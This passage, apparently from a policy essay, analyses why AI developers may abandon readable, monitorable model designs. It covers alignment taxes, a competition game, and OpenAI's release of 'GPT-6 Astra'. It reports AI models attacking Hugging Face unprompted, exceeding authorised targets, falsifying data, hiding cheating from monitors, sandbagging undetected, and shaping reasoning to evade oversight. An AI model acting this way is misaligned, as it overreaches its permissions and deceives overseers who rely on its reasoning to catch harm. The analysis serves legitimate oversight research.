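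*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* found that the advantage of building in symmetry grew with compute. Ten times more compute cut the loss of a network without built-in symmetry by about 28%, and that of the most elaborate equivariant network by about 60%. The advantage also grew when the researchers measured compute in hours of processor time. Penalising the unconstrained network for breaking the symmetry did not change its scaling exponent. However, the networks differed in more than symmetry, and each had to fit on a single processor.

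There is also some evidence against the need for equivariance. Brehmer and colleagues note that the developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, found no benefit from equivariance and used an ordinary architecture with rotated training examples. So did the developers of a model that predicts the shapes of molecules. The force-field study cites several non-equivariant force fields that perform well, including one by Rhodes and colleagues from 2025. These are useful counterexamples, but they don't show how equivariant models would have scaled with the same data and compute.

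### What this means for the three views

Networks built to be readable inside had no performance advantage to begin with, so they can't support the sceptics' claim that such advantages shrink with scale. The disadvantage of sparse networks does fit the sceptics' argument that constraints limit what a network can learn. Equivariant networks count against the broader claim that built-in knowledge loses its value with scale, because their lead survived a thousandfold increase in compute in one study and widened in another.

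Equivariance therefore supports the view that gains from structure can last, but not that readability produces them. The most favourable interpretation of Guide Labs' results is that readable internals carry a modest penalty that becomes easier to accept as models grow.

The third view, that structure stays useful while becoming less readable, is harder to judge. Steerling's unnamed concepts and residual give it room to improve in ways that people can't follow, yet most of Guide Labs' readability measures improved with scale in small models. Guide Labs could test this view by reporting the share of predictions that comes from named concepts alone. If that share fell in larger models while the combined share from named and unnamed concepts stayed near 88%, the concept layer would still be working, but people could read less of it.

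## What developers gain and lose by keeping readable designs

A company that builds a readable model pays for any performance penalty and profits from any gain. It will keep the design if

G + V > S

where G is the money value of the performance gain, V is the design's other value to the company, and S is what an opaque design would save. V includes easier debugging and audits, lower liability and more trust from customers.

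Suppose an opaque model costs $1 billion to train, and a readable one needs 1.5 times as much compute to perform equally well. If compute is the only cost, the readable model costs $1.5 billion, or $500 million more. G is zero because the two perform equally well, so the company will keep the readable model only if V exceeds $500 million.

A readable design with a compute-equivalent gain of *g* costs 1/*g* times as much as an opaque one with the same performance. If the opaque model costs $1 billion and *g* is about 0.67, the readable model costs about $1.5 billion. If *g* were 1.5, the readable model would cost about $667 million, and a developer would choose it even if nobody read its reasoning.

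Even if the compute ratio stays constant, the extra cost also grows with the size of the training run. A design that needs 1.5 times the compute adds $5 million to a $10 million run and $5 billion to a $10 billion run. A developer could therefore drop the design even if the ratio never rises, unless V grows too. V may well grow, since a hidden fault does more damage in a model that more people use.

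An incident in July 2026 shows that V can be substantial. Several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, as saying that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring system would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

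The effect on liability is less clear. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, but a company may not want to be more accountable. A readable record could help the company show in court that it took reasonable care, or help the other side show that it ignored a warning. Developers may also gain less from customers' trust than they could, because they often give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

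### Benefits to other people

Much of the benefit of a readable design goes to people who neither build nor buy it. Suppose readable reasoning lowers the chance of an incident that would cost society $100 billion, and the reduction is one percentage point. That is worth $1 billion on average. If the company would bear only 5% of the losses, through damages and lost sales, its share of that benefit is $50 million. If debugging and other private benefits are worth another $300 million to the company, V is $350 million. That is less than the $500 million cost, so the company switches to the opaque design, even though the readable design's total benefit to everyone, including the company, is $1.3 billion.

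Competition can make this worse. Suppose two such companies, A and B, both use readable designs. Either would gain $150 million by switching away from them. But the switch would cost the other company $200 million on average, because an incident at one would bring distrust and new restrictions for both. The table shows each company's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with both staying readable.

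| | B stays readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −200, B: +150 |
| A switches | A: +150, B: −200 | A: −50, B: −50 |

A and B are each $150 million better off switching, whatever the other does. Both therefore switch and lose $50 million each, although both would have preferred that neither did. The LessWrong commentary *astra is hard to monitor* makes the same argument, describing monitorable reasoning as both a private and a public good and predicting that AI companies will give up too much of it by default.

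### Relying on a negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance or money that a developer gives up for a safer design. A negative tax, like the one OpenAI reported for process supervision, is attractive because the developer gains by choosing the safer design. If a readable design is cheaper for the same performance, competition will lead even companies that don't care about safety to adopt it.

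Chain of thought is the best example of a readable design that also improves performance. Developers adopted it because it raised scores. As a side effect, it gave people who wanted to supervise models a record of the models' reasoning, and no regulation has produced anything comparable.

This argument is weak because the gain gives developers a reason to keep a readable design only while it lasts. Design B in the earlier worked example starts with a compute-equivalent gain of 32, which developers would want to keep. By C = 32,768 the gain has fallen to 0.18, so a developer spending $1 billion on Design B could get the same performance from an end-to-end design for about $180 million. The gain can fall this far even if the design's safety benefits stay the same.

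Two further objections apply even while a readable design improves performance. Developers will compare it with the best alternative they know of, so if a new opaque method performs better, keeping the readable design means giving up performance, even though the design itself is no worse than before. The improvement may also come from a part of the design that doesn't have to be readable, such as the working memory that written steps provide.

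A temporary gain is still worth having. While it lasts, developers can build monitoring software, auditors can learn what to look for, and customers can get used to asking for records. This raises V, so developers might keep the readable design despite a modest penalty later. But companies could come to rely on a method of oversight that they later abandon. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's Joshua Achiam considers readable chains of thought too fragile to be a long-term basis for safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that people should not break something useful before they have a replacement.

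### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a tradeoff developers can make for readability. The researchers trained a family of models of different sizes, with pretraining compute that varied about a hundredfold. They then applied reinforcement learning to all of them and tested each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

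The small model needed more inference compute than the large one, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI also uses the term for a small loss of capability. A developer with a fixed amount of extra compute can let the large model reason for longer or switch to the small one, which will be easier to monitor but slightly less capable.

OpenAI's summary doesn't give a figure for the tax, but a hypothetical example shows how it arises. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens therefore uses about 2 × 10^14 operations. If a model with 20 billion parameters needs 10,000 tokens to do equally well, it uses twice as many, or 4 × 10^14. The smaller model will probably also take longer to answer, a delay that OpenAI left out of its comparison.

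The extra cost of running a readable design recurs with every answer, unlike the cost of a training run. A company that spends $2 billion a year running its models would spend another $2 billion a year if it switched all of them to readable designs.

The evidence for the trade-off is fairly limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results clearly differed from the pattern of the others. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training, which were mathematics, science and coding. A small model may not be able to match a large one on unfamiliar work, however long it reasons. Developers at the frontier may have no small model to switch to, because their customers pay for what only the largest model can do.

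OpenAI also tested an approach that takes less compute. After a model had answered, researchers asked it follow-up questions, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer, and monitored the reasoning it wrote in response. The follow-up questions helped most when the original reasoning was short. Researchers learned more from the new reasoning than from the new answers. A developer can limit the questions to cases that look suspicious, so most answers would need no extra compute.

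### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Another option is to change the reasoning of the model a developer already has. *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about its own output. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, each with its own reasoning and output.
2. The researchers calculate how probable each output is after its own reasoning, and after the reasoning from each of the other responses.
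3. The reward is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the average over all the responses, adjusted for the length of the output.

Suppose there are four responses, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.35, or about 0.83. If the reasoning were filler, the output would be equally probable after all four, and the reward would be zero.

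Training focuses on the least informative reasoning. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, since it could otherwise earn the reward by inventing a private code. Training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to fool a particular one.

The researchers tested the method by first training GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which made the reasoning harder to monitor. They then applied their method and measured how much monitorability it restored and how much of the reduction in tokens remained. Another language model scored monitorability from 0 to 4.

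| Test | Monitorability lost by shortening | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 0.31 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.09 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.24 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

An alternative to the new method is to send some questions to the original model and the rest to the shortened one. Sending 20% to the original would recover about 20% of the lost monitorability and give up about 20% of the savings. On GPQA, the new method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while giving up the same share of the savings, so it was much better than mixing the models. On AIME, it recovered 23.6% of the loss and gave up 27.5% of the savings, which is slightly worse than mixing them.

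If shortening had cut the average response from 10,000 tokens to 5,000, the GPQA result would mean a rise to about 5,990. The model would then cost roughly 20% more to run than the shortened version, far less than the doubling in the smaller-model example.

A harder test used a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to cheat on programming problems and hide this from a monitor. The monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating at first, and 37.4% after the model received the new training. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the model was instead rewarded just for writing more, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating, so length doesn't explain the improvement. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating after the new training, and nobody has published a test of the method on a model as capable as Astra.

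### OpenAI's decision to release Astra

OpenAI faced a version of this choice with GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. In the system card, OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. It released Astra anyway, citing its better alignment. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
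| Went beyond the authorised target on very hard or impossible tasks | 48% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Falsified data in a test by Apollo Research | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
| Followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Reasoning mentioned a possible test in the simulated coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

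Astra does better in the first three rows. The fourth row, which covers chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, is a bad sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to mislead a monitor. In one example, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a desk, as instructed, and still answered an unrelated question correctly.

*astra is hard to monitor* argues that some of OpenAI's evidence for better alignment depends on monitoring Astra's reasoning. A monitor that sees less will raise fewer flags even if the model behaves no better. But to fully explain the fall from 73 flags to 34, the monitor would have to catch serious misbehaviour less than half as often in Astra as in Sol. That drop seems too large, particularly because monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real.

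The 0% result is based on Astra's actions rather than its writing, but it may not carry over to other situations. The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar simulation in which Astra attempted a hard security exercise and internet access appeared to be open by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade using it. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, warned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often mentioned that it might be in a test.

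OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The monitor reads both Astra's actions and its reasoning. In a test where researchers told Astra to sabotage OpenAI's own systems, a specialised monitor that could also read both caught nearly every successful attempt. However, OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests, when told to, without monitors detecting it.

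OpenAI infers that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks it can do without written reasoning, since it cannot yet hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. *astra is hard to monitor* argues that this doesn't follow, because Astra could write out only the harmless parts of a harmful task. Similarly, people plotting a revolution can safely write down train times in a notebook that the police will read, as long as they don't write down the plot.

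By OpenAI's account, Astra became harder to monitor as it became more capable, and nobody chose that outcome. The decision to release it therefore doesn't quite fit the simple model in which a company chooses an opaque design to save money. OpenAI could release the model as it was or first restore the lost monitorability, for example by delaying release for more training. It had written in December 2025 that deploying stronger models safely might require a monitorability tax. With Astra, it relied mainly on alignment, backed by more monitoring. OpenAI has not published an estimate of what the restoration would have cost, so outsiders can't tell how highly it valued monitorability.

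Astra also shows how a decline can reinforce itself. Monitors given only actions became more effective, while monitors given everything generally became less effective, so the extra benefit of reading the reasoning shrank. As that benefit shrinks, V falls, and developers have less reason to keep reasoning readable in the next model.

### Reactions to Astra

The argument began two days before the release, when The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Kahn gives a commercial motive for the technique, which can reduce the compute needed for each prompt at a time when businesses are complaining about cost. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety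 to date".

Many critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set. They feared that if one company profited from using the technique a little, others might use it more, until models did most of their reasoning where people could not read it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Some critics softened their view after Pachocki gave a limit on the depth of Astra's computation.

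Pachocki's position is unusual for someone whose company had just released the model. He wants to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" and calls strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring a core research goal, but he expects such monitoring to become less reliable for reasons that don't depend on architecture. *astra is hard to monitor* also quotes his view that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, and he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards. According to Axios, he told reporters that OpenAI was already discussing "concrete standards" with outside organisations.

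Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that Astra is reliable in every setting. The November study that Pachocki co-wrote found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. This is more worrying than OpenAI's finding in December 2025 that reinforcement learning caused no meaningful harm in two large training runs. Other companies report similar trends. According to *Transparency Disclosures*, Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning is still legible, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models.

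### Publishing indicators

Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman, who wrote *Transparency Disclosures*, want developers to report five indicators with each major model:

- **Access:** whether qualified outsiders can see the full chain of thought and check relevant details of the architecture.
- **Naturalness:** how easily a person can follow the reasoning.
- **Faithfulness:** how well the reasoning matches the computation behind the answer.
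- **Detection:** how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor.
- **Uplift:** how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone.

Davies and Bearman chose these five from 21 candidates, judging how informative each was and how practical it would be to report and check. In their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, no company reported all five, but each of the five had been reported by at least one company. The proposal therefore seems feasible, but the companies' figures are not comparable, because each company uses its own tests and Davies and Bearman deliberately leave the choice of test open.

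Publishing the indicators could raise V by making a decline embarrassing. Davies and Bearman also hope it would reassure each company that its competitors are still paying to keep their models monitorable. Reassurance would help if a company wanted to switch only because it feared that a competitor already had. But in the earlier example, A gains $150 million by switching even if it knows that B will not, so reassurance would not change its decision.

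Astra is the best test so far. OpenAI's disclosure drew a lot of criticism, but the company released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, but good intentions and disclosure together did not prevent the decline.

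Disclosure is still useful because other measures depend on the information. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under the EU's code of practice for AI, companies file such reports with the EU's AI Office. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asks companies to also disclose how a base model's perplexity relates to the length of task it can do without written reasoning. OpenAI has published this relationship. If other companies did too, outsiders could estimate, before a model finishes training, how hard it will be to monitor.

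Outsiders can also check a company's claims without the company making its models' reasoning public. OpenAI found that it had accidentally let graders see the chain of thought in some training runs, and concluded that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Companies have reasons to limit access to the reasoning, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Sharing it only with a small group of trusted reviewers largely avoids both problems.

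### Agreements and limits on architecture

Developers could address the competition directly by agreeing not to switch. In the example, both companies would sign such an agreement, because each loses $50 million if both switch. But each would still gain $150 million by breaking it, so the penalty must exceed $150 million, or $300 million if outsiders would notice only half of all violations. Competition law may restrict agreements between rivals, so *astra is hard to monitor* suggests that companies could make parallel commitments instead.

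Existing promises are too vague to hold developers to readable designs. OpenAI says in its system card that it will not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises, but it doesn't specify the limit. An agreement among the leading American companies would not cover other developers, and the more the opaque design saves, the more they would gain by using it.

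A limit on architecture would be easier to specify. Companies could agree on a maximum NLS depth, Sheffield and colleagues' proposed measure of computation between readable points, and a reviewer with access to the design could check it before training. If latent reasoning came to require much less compute than reasoning in text, the limit would rule out the designs developers most wanted to use.

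A limit on architecture can prevent a sudden loss of readability but not a gradual one. It would not have prevented most of the decline that OpenAI describes, because better pretraining also reduces a model's need to write out its reasoning, as draganover points out. Nor would it keep written reasoning legible or accurate.

### Audits for buyers and regulators

Buyers can change the calculation by paying more for readable records. If a company earns $5 billion a year from customers who would pay 3% more for a model that outside auditors can monitor, V rises by $150 million a year. That would just offset the gain from switching in the example, if the other figures are also annual. Banks and hospitals have reason to want records they can check after a mistake. But buyers will pay only for what benefits them, which leaves out most of the harm to third parties, and they have no influence over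 models a developer uses only internally.

A regulator can require companies to pass an audit before they sell a model or use it for risky work. A company that would lose $2 billion in profit by failing will pay $500 million to pass. That gives it a reason to keep a readable design even when the design performs worse. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who compares the present situation to arguing about companies' finances on social media instead of relying on audited accounts.

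If auditors reward reasoning that looks harmless, they will give developers the same incentive as the penalty in Google's accidental experiment, which led the model to take more shortcuts without mentioning them. Auditors should instead give the model opportunities to misbehave, independently determine what it does, and measure how often a monitor catches misbehavior with and without access to the reasoning. Developers could then meet the standard with another oversight method that worked equally well, so the rule would remain useful if chains of thought stopped being informative.

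A requirement to use monitorable models is also easier to sustain if it covers only the uses where oversight matters most. Suppose a monitorable model costs twice as much to run as the alternative, and 10% of a company's use is high-risk. Requiring the monitorable model everywhere would double the company's running costs, while requiring it only for high-risk uses would raise them by 10%.
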